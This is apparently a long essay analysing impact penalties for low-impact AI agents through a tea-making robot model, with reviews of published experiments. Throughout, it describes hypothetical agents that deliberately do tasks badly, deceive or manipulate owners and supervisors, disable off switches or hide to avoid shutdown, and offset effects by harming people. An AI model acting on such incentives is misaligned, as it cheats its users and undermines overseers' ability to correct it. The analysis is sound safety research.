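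The robot makes excellent tea, collects the full task score and then insults the person. Lowering the penalty weight, λ, no longer helps. When the robot could only choose the quality of the tea, any λ below 1/12 made excellent tea the best choice. Now that it can also insult the person, excellent tea followed by an insult scores 1 − 3λ, while excellent tea alone scores 1 − 8λ. The robot therefore scores higher by adding the insult at any positive λ, until λ reaches 1/3 and it stops making tea.

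If the penalty applied at every step, as it does in the experiments, the robot would lose points for as long as the person stayed happy, so it would have a reason to end that happiness quickly. The starting-state baseline allows the same behavior in the tea model, though the robot would lower the person's satisfaction only to 4.

The 2020 paper suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is off the belt, and not just for removing it, so that the agent loses the reward if it puts the vase back. This approach doesn't protect the tea drinker. A robot rewarded for every state with an excellent cup of tea on the desk can still insult the person, because the insult doesn't change the tea. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward the person's enjoyment directly.

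### Doing nothing, one step at a time

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At every step, the agent compares acting with not acting from the current state of the world. It receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the step when it does so. After that, the vase stays intact by default, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change.

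Many effects take time, so comparing the world immediately after the two choices can miss them. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, nothing the agent does can save it, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. An inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing further, fixes this. The agent runs one rollout from the state after its action and another from the state in which it had done nothing, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty falls on the action that dropped it. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later steps and give more weight to the earlier ones.

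The rollouts affect how good the tea is, because a person enjoys tea some time after the robot serves it. Without rollouts, this enjoyment would be part of the default by the time it arrived, so the robot would never be penalized for it and would make excellent tea for any λ below 1/2. With rollouts, the robot predicts that serving tea of quality q leads to a satisfaction of 2 + 6q and that not serving it leads to 2. The penalty is again 2 + 6q, so the rollouts that protect the vase also lead the robot to make tasteless tea for any λ between 1/12 and 1/4.

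The robot makes tasteless tea only if it looks ahead while brewing. If excellent tea is already in the pot, then at λ = 0.1 serving it earns 1 point and loses 0.6, a net gain of 0.4, so the robot serves it. But a robot that plans ahead while brewing can compare that 0.4 with the 0.5 points it would earn by serving tasteless tea, which brings no penalty for the person's mood, so it brews the tea badly.

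Once the person is happy, however, the robot has no reason to change that. Doing nothing would leave their satisfaction at 8, so a remark that lowered it to 2 would count as 6 new units of change, plus 1 for the remark itself. The full set of scores at λ = 0.1, with the first two baselines applied to the final state, is:

| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent tea, then a spoiled mood | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
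| Excellent tea | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tea of quality 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Tasteless tea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No tea | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the motive to spoil the person's mood after the tea, but not the motive to spoil the tea.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested the baselines on agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their surroundings. They varied the baseline and kept the measure of change the same. With the starting-state baseline, the agent interfered by stopping a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase from the belt and then put it back. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it behaved well in all five tests, which also checked whether it would injure a worker or disable an off switch. This is better evidence about baselines than the later SafeLife comparison,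 which changed several things at once. But these tests, like the bread test, could not reveal an agent that did its task badly on purpose.

The stepwise inaction baseline also has a serious failure. Suppose a system's task is to build a working nuclear power plant. The plant is nearly finished and will soon start running, but the system hasn't yet added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will release dangerous radiation. That release is now the default, so preventing it counts as a large change, and the system has a reason to leave the safety features out.

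Rollouts don't solve this. They penalise the system for the step that makes the radiation inevitable, but the system can't get those points back by adding the safety features later. It could install them first, but only if it predicted the danger in time and the order of construction allowed it. A tea robot could end up in the same position if it lit the gas and then detected a towel beside the flame. If the fire would count as 100 units of change, the robot would lose 10 points at λ = 0.1 for turning off the gas.

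In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so it has no reason to close the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the house with one in which the vase is still standing, so closing the door reduces its penalty.

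Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. But the open door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas the safe vase was the purpose of the rescue. The stepwise inaction baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting. The revised version of the 2018 paper favoured this baseline, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended measuring from the start instead and relying on the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind. The tea robot would then go back to insulting the person unless the designer had remembered to reward the person's enjoyment.

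Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing during that period. This restarts the inaction baseline at intervals. The agent would close a door it had opened, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. Such a reversal could be harmful if people had since come to depend on what it did. Naiff and Goel think some unwanted offsetting over short periods may not be too bad. But a robot can serve tea and then offset its effect by insulting the drinker, all within a few minutes, so a period long enough for useful tidying up would probably also allow the insult.

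Another objection is that the stepwise inaction baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defines an inconsistent agent as one that would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Such an agent can lose reward for nothing. A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the inconsistency to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do in future, such as the measure that Turner and colleagues use, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step. A penalty on the person's satisfaction doesn't depend on the robot's future options, so this objection mostly shouldn't apply to the tea model.

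Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent is driving along a winding road, the car will crash if the agent stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent judged against doing nothing wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that the agent might stop steering because that is the least disruptive action.

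A better default for the car would be to keep following the road. For the tea robot, it would be to make an ordinary cup of tea. If the default were a cup of quality 0.8, the robot would match it for any λ above 1/12, and the person would get good tea. But Krakovna and colleagues expect such a default to be hard to define without reference to a particular task. For tea, the designer would have to specify what an ordinary cup tastes like.

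## Which changes are counted

The penalty λ·d(sₜ, bₜ) also depends on d, the rule that turns a departure from the baseline into a number. Krakovna and colleagues call d the deviation measure. The tea model's measure is very simple and counts satisfaction directly. Most proposed measures don't include satisfaction as a term, but it can still affect them indirectly.

### Distance between physical states

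The most literal measure adds up how far every particle is from where it would otherwise have been:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the position of particle i in the actual world and x′ᵢ is its position in the baseline. Satisfaction contributes to this sum, since a better mood presumably involves some difference in the brain, but its contribution is negligible. A cup of tea contains about 8 × 10²⁴ water molecules, and the robot moves all of them regardless of how the tea tastes. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an AI does or doesn't do leaves particles arranged differently, and that these differences compound over time. Because the weather is chaotic, boiling a kettle will eventually change the position of nearly every air molecule on Earth.

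Suppose making any tea causes C units of this kind of change, and good flavour adds ε more, a tiny amount compared with C. The robot makes tea only if λC is below about 1. When λ is that small, the penalty for good flavour is at most about ε/C points, far less than the 0.5 points that good flavour earns, so the robot makes either excellent tea or none.

The person gets good tea but no protection, because flooding the kitchen would also add very little to C. The same problem arises on a larger scale for an AI that has to cool a data centre. Running the cooling system normally and bringing on an ice age would rearrange the molecules of the atmosphere by about the same amount, so a penalty on particle positions gives the AI almost no reason to choose the cooling system.

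Counting changes to larger objects helps. The SafeLife penalty of λ for every altered cell also measures physical distance, and it reduced damage in levels where nothing moved by itself. But Turner and colleagues note that penalties on changes of state don't distinguish between moving a box and wedging it irreversibly into a corner.

### A list of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein want to ignore differences that don't matter, such as whether the atoms of the US president are slightly further to the left. They propose describing each possible world w by a list of values, V_w, for millions or billions of chosen variables. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world. If X is the event that the AI is switched on and ¬X the event that it isn't, one version of the penalty is:

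R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI works out how likely each list is with and without its own involvement, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They don't expect any one of these to matter much, but they hope an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing at least some of them.

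For the same reason, the variables don't need careful definitions. The stock exchange figure could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The designer must leave out variables that are too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, but the whole county's consumption could stay on the list.

The person's satisfaction counts if it is on the list of variables. Suppose it is the only one and the robot can predict it with certainty. Satisfaction is 2 without tea and 8 with excellent tea, so excellent tea raises the probability of an 8 from zero to one, and R = 1. A faintly flavoured cup that raised satisfaction to 3 would also give R = 1, because the formula measures changes in probability, not how much satisfaction changes. Only tasteless tea gives R = 0. Excellent tea scores 1 − λ and tasteless tea scores 0.5, so the robot makes tasteless tea when λ is above 0.5.

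The result also depends on how finely the list records satisfaction. Armstrong and Levinstein note that continuous variables need to be divided into sensible bins. If the list records only whether satisfaction is below 5, any tea with a quality below 1/2 counts as no change. The robot then has an incentive to make tea just below that quality. This tea scores nearly 0.75, which is higher than the score for excellent tea when λ is above 0.25.

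If satisfaction isn't on the list, it can still count through what a satisfied person does, provided the variables are small-scale enough to show it. If someone in a good mood stayed up late with the lights on, the extra electricity would show on the household's meter but be lost among thousands of other households in the county's figures. A designer who wants good tea should therefore prefer large-scale variables, although these are also less likely to show a broken vase.

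With billions of variables, the formula as written would probably ignore both the tea and the vase. Any complete list of values is extremely unlikely with or without the AI, so the largest difference in probability is tiny unless the AI makes the future much more predictable. This may suit Armstrong and Levinstein's main concern, an AI that takes over and arranges the world to fit its goal. They say that "softer" versions could work as well. But a version sensitive enough to protect one household's vase would probably be sensitive to the householder's mood too.

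They also suggest asking how much it matters, from the point of view of many different goals, whether the AI was switched on:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any utility function from a large set, S is any collection of other facts about the world, and E is the expected value. The set should include nearly everything that people may really care about, plus other utility functions to guard against loopholes. The drinker's enjoyment of their tea belongs in the set, and because the measure uses an absolute value, an improvement counts as much as a loss. Of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures, this one comes closest to what people value, so it is also the most likely to penalise good tea.

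### Traces that the agent leaves

Another way to define low impact is by whether anyone could later tell that the AI had been active. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today could work out whether that person existed, their impact was probably very low.

To turn this into a number, they imagine an ideal investigator who receives randomly chosen pieces of data about the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The measure is the smallest share of the data, ρ, that satisfies either of two conditions:

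E′[P(g | X, b) / P(g | ¬X, b)] > 10, or E′[P(g | ¬X, b) / P(g | X, b)] > 10

Here g is the random sample containing a share ρ of the data, b is background knowledge, and E′ is the AI's own estimate of what the investigator would find. The investigator stops when the data are expected to be ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. An AI that takes over the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough. A large ρ means a small impact, so a penalty would have to use something like 1 − ρ.

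A memorable cup of tea leaves traces of this kind, whether it is very good or shockingly bad. The person might describe it in a diary, tell a friend or still remember it decades later, and people often complain at greater length than they praise. The tea that leaves the fewest traces is probably an ordinary cup that the person forgets by the evening, so this measure favours forgettable tea over tasteless tea. The result also depends on when the traces are measured. Nearly all trace of the person's mood that afternoon will have vanished after fifty years, but an investigator could look at their face five minutes after the tea.

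Armstrong and Levinstein's most abstract proposal, which would count the tea even less, compares the overall shapes of the two probability distributions over future worlds, using properties such as means, variances and peaks. They expect a powerful AI to concentrate the probability on the futures it wants. One person enjoying a cup of tea wouldn't have that effect. They worry that an AI might reshape the world to suit its goal and still produce a distribution that looks similar by these measures.

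### What the agent could still achieve

Other researchers measure change by its effect on what the agent is able to do next. The simplest version asks how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as:

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, and decreases the longer it takes to get there. If γ is 1, the time doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is 1 − Reach(sₜ; bₜ).

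This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a box that blocks the agent's path. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore make the exact baseline state unreachable and receive the maximum penalty, and the agent took the quicker one with all three baselines.

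A tea robot with this penalty would reach the maximum penalty as soon as it steeped the leaves. After that, neither improving the flavour nor causing a flood would increase the penalty.

Relative reachability fixes this by averaging over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(Reach(bₜ; s) − Reach(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is how many there are. For each state s, the agent compares how easily it could get there from the baseline with how easily it can get there now, and counts only the losses. Pushing the box into a corner makes it impossible to reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. Agents with this measure took the longer, safer route.

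The person's satisfaction doesn't count directly here. A state in which the person is happy and one in which they are glum are equally good if the robot can reach the same states from both. Moods pass, so whichever tea the robot serves now, it could probably still bring about either mood tomorrow. The memory of the tea lasts longer. After an excellent cup, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the person has never had one, but a tasteless cup rules out a similar set of states. Neither effect gives the robot much reason to spoil the tea.

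Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with goals. They start from the idea that designers often get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed whatever the correct goal requires. The designers don't know the correct goal in advance, so Turner and colleagues have the agent preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. The agent's score for taking action a in state s is:

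r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here r is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. Dividing by the total for doing nothing turns the penalty into a proportion of what the agent could otherwise have achieved.

Turner and colleagues' auxiliary goals had nothing to do with side effects. For each goal, they gave every state in a small grid environment a random value between 0 and 1, and they trained the agent for 6,000 episodes. They normally used 30 such goals, but five were enough. This suggests that some actions, such as wedging a box into a corner, make many different goals harder for an agent to pursue. If different goals had little in common, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of random ones before any happened to protect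 the box.

The division also gives λ a fairly clear meaning in these environments. The episode ends when the agent reaches its target, after which it can't score on any auxiliary goal. The penalty is then exactly λ and the task reward is 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. They used a single auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically. The agent first moved about at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it observed into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and nearly four million learning the actual task with the penalty. These are the results compared with an agent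 trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, no spawners | 27.8% | Higher |
| Building patterns, no spawners, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |

The method helped in every task, but by very different amounts. When the researchers reran the first task on other levels to compare settings, the default version still caused just over half of the side effects, so the 27.8% may be a favourable case. They also tested the agents on the same levels used in training, usually sets of eight. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the worst version with a penalty caused fewer than the agent without one. Raising the penalty's weight from the usual 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and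 at higher weights it stopped moving.

The tea drinker's satisfaction can still affect the penalty because it can change what the robot is able to achieve. A pleased owner might give the robot more to do, along with a bigger budget or access to more rooms, while a displeased owner might switch it off. This doesn't happen in SafeLife, where nobody cares what the agent does.

Suppose the robot could score 10 on its auxiliary goals if it made no tea. The table ignores the small cost of using up tea and time:

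| Tea | What the owner does | Auxiliary score the robot could get | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Gives the robot more to do | 15 | 1 − 0.5λ |
| Ordinary (quality 1/2) | Nothing | 10 | 0.75 |
| Tasteless | Switches the robot off | 0 | 0.5 − λ |
| None | Nothing | 10 | 0 |

The robot makes excellent tea if the weight λ is below 0.5 and ordinary tea, to avoid impressing its owner, if λ is above 0.5. It never makes tasteless tea, because the owner would switch it off, which would be a large change. An owner who reacts strongly to bad tea therefore gets better tea from this robot than from the one in the original model.

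The robot has to look far enough ahead for this to happen. If it only compares serving tea now with waiting one step, serving may seem to change very little, because the robot could still please the owner at the next step. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with an off switch. Suppose the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point per step, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points more than being shut down. But the agent could wait one step and disable it then, so the single-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. An agent that learned with this comparison disabled the switch, while agents that compared longer rollouts did not.

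### Gains and losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues show that this choice is independent of the rest of the design. They write both measures as a weighted sum:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(bₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each Vₓ is a quantity that might change, such as the reachability of a state or the best attainable score on a goal, and wₓ is its weight. The function f is either max(z, 0), which counts only losses, or |z|, which counts any change.

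A designer could also have the penalty count only losses of satisfaction. In the tea model, the robot then makes good tea again, as it would if the penalty ignored satisfaction, but it still has a reason not to insult anyone.

Turner and colleagues admit that penalising gains seems odd, since nobody minds an agent becoming better able to pursue the correct goal. They penalise gains because people must be able to correct the agent. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. It can't finish its task once it is off, so it has a reason to hide in the factory. Hiding increases what it can achieve compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Overman and Bayati similarly say that counting both gains and losses helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

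Krakovna and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in an environment where the agent can disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. With the starting-state baseline, they always left it alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The researchers also note that penalising gains can prevent an agent from making improvements that people want. In the tea example, it could prevent the agent from making tea that tastes good.

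People have good reason to limit how much more powerful a robot becomes, but much less reason to limit how much someone enjoys a drink. A designer could therefore count any change in the robot's abilities but only losses in the person's satisfaction.

This doesn't always prevent tasteless tea, because pleasing the owner can also keep the robot switched on. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner will switch the robot off unless the tea is good. The robot can then expect to achieve 5 on its auxiliary goals if it makes no tea or tasteless tea, and 10 if it makes excellent tea. Because excellent tea doubles what the robot can expect to achieve, making it scores 1 − λ, while making tasteless tea scores 0.5. When λ is above 0.5, the robot makes tasteless tea. The penalty that stops the robot from hiding from its owner also stops it from doing its job well enough to persuade the owner to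 keep it.

Counting only losses also requires someone to decide which direction is a loss. This is easy for satisfaction, but most of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, such as the air pressure in a city, have no obviously better direction. And if the penalty doesn't apply to gains in satisfaction, it doesn't discourage the robot from putting a drug in the tea that makes the person blissfully happy and less likely to interrupt the robot.

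### Why mental states might need to count

If penalizing changes in a person's satisfaction leads the robot to make tasteless tea, a designer might exclude mental states from the penalty. The robot could then falsely tell the person that the house is on fire just to get them out of its way, because speaking causes little physical change and the penalty would ignore the person's fear.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, study an agent's side effects on what people know and believe. An agent can create false beliefs by saying something untrue, by doing something that people misinterpret, or by secretly changing something so that a true belief becomes false. It can also leave people ignorant, for instance by moving their belongings somewhere they don't know about. Giving someone a true belief can also do harm, as when a person who thinks the mall is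 closed might stay safely at home during a pandemic until a virtual assistant tells them it is open.

Klassen and colleagues don't try to hold beliefs still. Their robot acts first, a person acts afterwards, and the robot's reward includes how well it expects the person to do. At its last step, the robot receives:

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

Here r is the ordinary task reward, s is the state in which the robot leaves the room, and h is everything the person has observed. V(h, s) is the reward the person can expect from then on. The robot may not know what the person wants, so it averages over several possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂, which were 1 and 4.01 in the experiments, set how much the task and the person count. Including h matters because the same kitchen can be easy or hard to use depending on what the person believes about it. If the robot moves the plates, a person who saw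 it happen can find them at once, but anyone else will look in the wrong cupboard.

The experiments are set in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to do a task of their own. The person can't see what the robot did or look inside closed cupboards, and loses one point for each action they take. In the first three experiments, the robot has to take dishes from one cupboard and utensils from another, and it can put them back anywhere. In the fourth, the floor is wet, and the robot knocks over the warning sign if it takes the quickest route. In the fifth, the robot can leave a cupboard open, which would reveal expired food.

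Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with one that cared only about its own task and one that took the person into account but assumed that they could see everything. The table gives the extra points that the person lost because of the robot:

| What happens | Task only | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
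| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The third robot returned everything to its original place, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. This took four extra steps to put things back and two to avoid the sign. The second robot is the most informative comparison because it also cared about the person but still let them slip on the floor. It assumed they could see the water and didn't need a sign.

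These are only five small scenarios, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. Learning what a real person wants and believes would be much harder. Whether an agent needs this knowledge is a separate dispute.

This approach would produce good tea. If V is the person's satisfaction, better tea raises the robot's score both through the task and through V. Klassen and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't reward improvements. It counts either the person's expected value or what they could have expected at the start, whichever is smaller. The robot then neither gains nor loses by making the person happier than they were at the start, so any credit for quality in the task is enough to get excellent tea.

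The approach doesn't rule out deception. It discourages false beliefs only if they reduce the reward the person can expect, and Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct way to penalise other false beliefs. A robot could serve tasteless tea and tell the person it is a rare and delicate blend. If the person believed this and enjoyed the tea, the robot would have no reason to tell them the truth.

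Penalising every change in belief would be too strict. Once there is a cup of tea on the desk, the person ought to believe it is there. A robot that lost points for changing this belief might put the tea down quietly and leave without mentioning it. In an earlier version of the paper, Klassen and colleagues similarly say that a proposal to reward agents for keeping people's beliefs stable may be undesirable if the world is changing.

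They also warn that an AI that tries to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, and give the example of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting the reader. A penalty on losses of satisfaction works for tea, but it would give the news app a reason to hide bad news, because bad news makes people less satisfied. A penalty on any change in satisfaction would give it a reason to hide good news as well.

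### What satisfied people do next

Even if the agent isn't penalized for satisfying someone, it might be penalized for the consequences of that satisfaction. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and his vote decides the election for her.

In a later version of the case, the AI knows how each breakfast would affect the vote of a man called Charlie. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, a normal breakfast, but if he gets them he will vote for Bob. An AI with an impact penalty typically serves the apricots. Suppose biscuits earn it 1 point and apricots 0.9, and a different election result counts as 1,000 units of change. The AI then serves biscuits only if the penalty's weight λ is below 0.0001.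 Excluding Charlie's satisfaction from the penalty makes no difference, because the penalty comes from his vote.

Armstrong and Levinstein think the choice of breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. This is one reason they measure impact by what the AI can predict in advance. In their version of the story, the AI can't predict the vote, so Alice's chances are about the same whatever the voter eats, and the AI can serve biscuits without a large penalty. But if the AI can predict the vote, as in the later version, their measure could penalise the biscuits too.

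Biscuits may also be the wrong choice, because an agent that is allowed to tip any close decision could have a lot of influence over important features of the world, even if something trivial might have tipped each decision anyway. This is easier to accept in a stranger version of the case, where the AI can make either a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast", which is tastier, more filling and more nutritious than anything else in existence and which no one else can make. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after a mega-breakfast. Many people would probably feel that the AI should make the normal one rather than use such a meal to decide an election. If so, it seems that it should also serve Charlie the apricots.

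The second conclusion doesn't have to follow from the first. Any cook might have served Charlie biscuits, so an AI that does the same isn't affecting the election in an unusual way. It also matters why the AI chooses the meal. If it considers only what people like to eat, its choices will tip some close elections but probably won't consistently favour one side. The danger is greater if its goal depends on who wins, because it could then choose meals to influence the result. A penalty that counts only the size of the change treats both cases alike, so the AI serves Charlie apricots in both.

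## Separating the wanted effects of a task from the unwanted ones

A penalty based only on the size of a change discourages a task's intended effects as well as its side effects. Writers on low-impact AI have invented several cases in which this goes wrong, and some closely resemble the tasteless tea.

### Pink cars, cancer cures and small requests

Suppose an AI paints someone's car pink. The owner will notice and post about it online, which changes what many people know and what many computers store. These changes are hard to reverse and wouldn't happen without the paint. An AI that has to finish the job while keeping the world close to the baseline could therefore trick the owner into thinking the car is still its old colour.

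Suppose a pink car earns 1 point, the paint counts as 2 units of change, the owner's reaction counts as 6 and the trick adds 1. Painting the car then scores 1 − 8λ, while painting it and tricking the owner scores 1 − 3λ. At any positive λ below 1/3, painting with the trick scores higher than painting alone or doing nothing. Excellent tea gets the same two scores, 1 − 8λ without an insult afterwards and 1 − 3λ with one.

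As with the tea, the penalty applies to the state of mind the person wanted when they made the request. The tea robot reduces the penalty by making worse tea, but the painter does paint the car pink and then has to deceive the person. Enough credit for flavour therefore fixes the tea, whereas a task score that covered every detail of the paintwork would not remove the painter's motive to deceive.

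The stepwise inaction baseline only partly helps. Once the car is pink, the owner will notice by default, so tricking them afterwards counts as a new change. But an AI that plans ahead can give the owner tinted glasses first. The glasses count as 1 unit, and the paint then counts as only 2, because the owner never sees the new colour.

Suppose an AI cures cancer, which lowers the death rate. If it is penalized for changing the death rate, it can score better by killing as many people as the cure saves. This is offsetting, like the insult after the tea, except that the harm falls on other people and the patients keep their cure. It works because the penalty is based on a total. If the cure saves a million people and the AI kills a million others, the death rate stays the same, but a penalty based on each person's survival would count two million changes. Similarly, a tea robot penalized for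 changing the household's average satisfaction could make one person excellent tea and upset somebody else.

People might use a low-impact AI for one step in a larger plan, such as preventing a more dangerous AI from taking over. The plan would have enormous effects if it worked, so the AI has a reason to carry out its step in whichever way makes the plan least likely to work. Like the robot that makes tasteless tea, it would do what people asked but in a way that makes the result less useful.

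An agent can also reduce its impact by changing what people ask for. Suppose a system receives one task a day and predicts that its supervisor will ask for something drastic tomorrow, such as a new ice age. It could wait, or it could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Either task earns 1 point, but the ice age counts as 1,000 units of change and setting the table counts as 2. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 points per unit, the system would refuse the ice age and score 0, but it would score 0.8 for setting the table. It therefore gains from the manipulation as long as the manipulation itself counts as less than 8 units.

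A tea robot could do something similar by serving tea so bad that the person never asks it to cook dinner. Exempting satisfaction from the penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would be avoiding the impact of the dinner. The right behaviour is also less obvious than with the tea, because a company that sold the system to thousands of strangers might prefer one that steered them away from ice ages.

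When researchers first collected these cases, every impact penalty published by then, in its default form, seemed to fail this one. The stepwise inaction baseline is harder to judge. If each rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after the current step, the agent ignores tomorrow's request in both, so comparing them gives it no reason to interfere. But an agent that adds up its scores over several days would still score higher with the smaller request.

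### Exempting what follows from the task

The obvious fix is to leave the effects of completing the task out of the penalty. The robot is then not penalized for the tea drinker's satisfaction, so it no longer has a reason to spoil the tea. Similarly, an agent isn't penalized when the car's owner notices the paint or when the death rate falls.

But the exemption also covers pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Once the car is pink, the AI has completed its task, and everything the machines do afterwards follows from the paint. The exemption would also remove the penalty for drugging the tea, just as counting only losses of satisfaction does. If an addictive drug saved even a little money on tea leaves, the robot might use it.

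Lindner and colleagues suggest a more precise version, meant to separate good offsetting from bad, that uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The states that the goal causes, its "children" in the graph, are consequences of the task, and the agent must not interfere with them. It may undo its other effects. A robot could therefore close a door it had opened, but it couldn't insult someone to cancel out the pleasure of their tea.

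A rule against interfering with the effects of the goal protects the tea drinker after the tea arrives, but perhaps not before. If the goal is a cup of tea on the desk, the person's satisfaction is one of its effects, but the flavour isn't, because the robot determines the flavour while brewing. The rule would therefore leave the robot free to brew the tea badly. If the designer exempts satisfaction from the penalty, the robot brews well, but it could also cheer the person up with a lie. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to apply the idea to tasks that earn reward gradually and have no distinct goal.

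They also see problems with the alternative of rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm in the states that earn it. Ongoing reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. A robot that earned points for every minute of someone's enjoyment would have a reason to keep them drinking tea and to stay switched on.

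A narrower exemption would cover only consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the new color, but few lead to replicating machines. For the tea, the result depends on which ways of making it are counted. Suppose these are spread evenly over qualities from 0 to 1, and the exemption covers any rise in satisfaction that at least half of them would produce. Half of them raise satisfaction to 5 or more, so the robot makes tea of quality 1/2 for any λ between 1/12 and 3/8.

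If the designer counts every physically possible combination of leaves, water and time, most of the results are presumably awful, and the robot goes back to making tasteless tea. If the designer counts only the ways people make tea for guests, the tea is good, but the standard then comes from human habits. Typical consequences can also be the wrong standard. People who told an AI to shut down a nuclear plant would want it to release as little radiation as possible, even if most ways of shutting the plant down released more.

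Another exemption would cover whatever people choose to do in response to the agent, such as Charlie's vote after his biscuits. The agent could then cause harm through people. Suppose it would score highest if nanobots ate the world, and nearly as high if it made a tasty sandwich. If the penalty ignored human choices, the agent could talk people into building the nanobots. Published penalties prevent this, so the agent makes the sandwich. But an agent that is penalized for everything people do under its influence has a reason to steer its supervisor towards smaller requests.

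### Whether this takes human values

The difficulty with all of these exemptions is that they depend on what people want. That is why it's fine for people to notice that they no longer have cancer, but not for a cure to replicate and consume the biosphere. Size doesn't separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. A cancer cure reduces hospitals' income and increases the world's population, which are huge changes, while replicating paint that killed one bystander would have changed much less. If the designer has to teach the agent which effects are good, the design loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive. Miles makes essentially the same objection to exempting good side effects.

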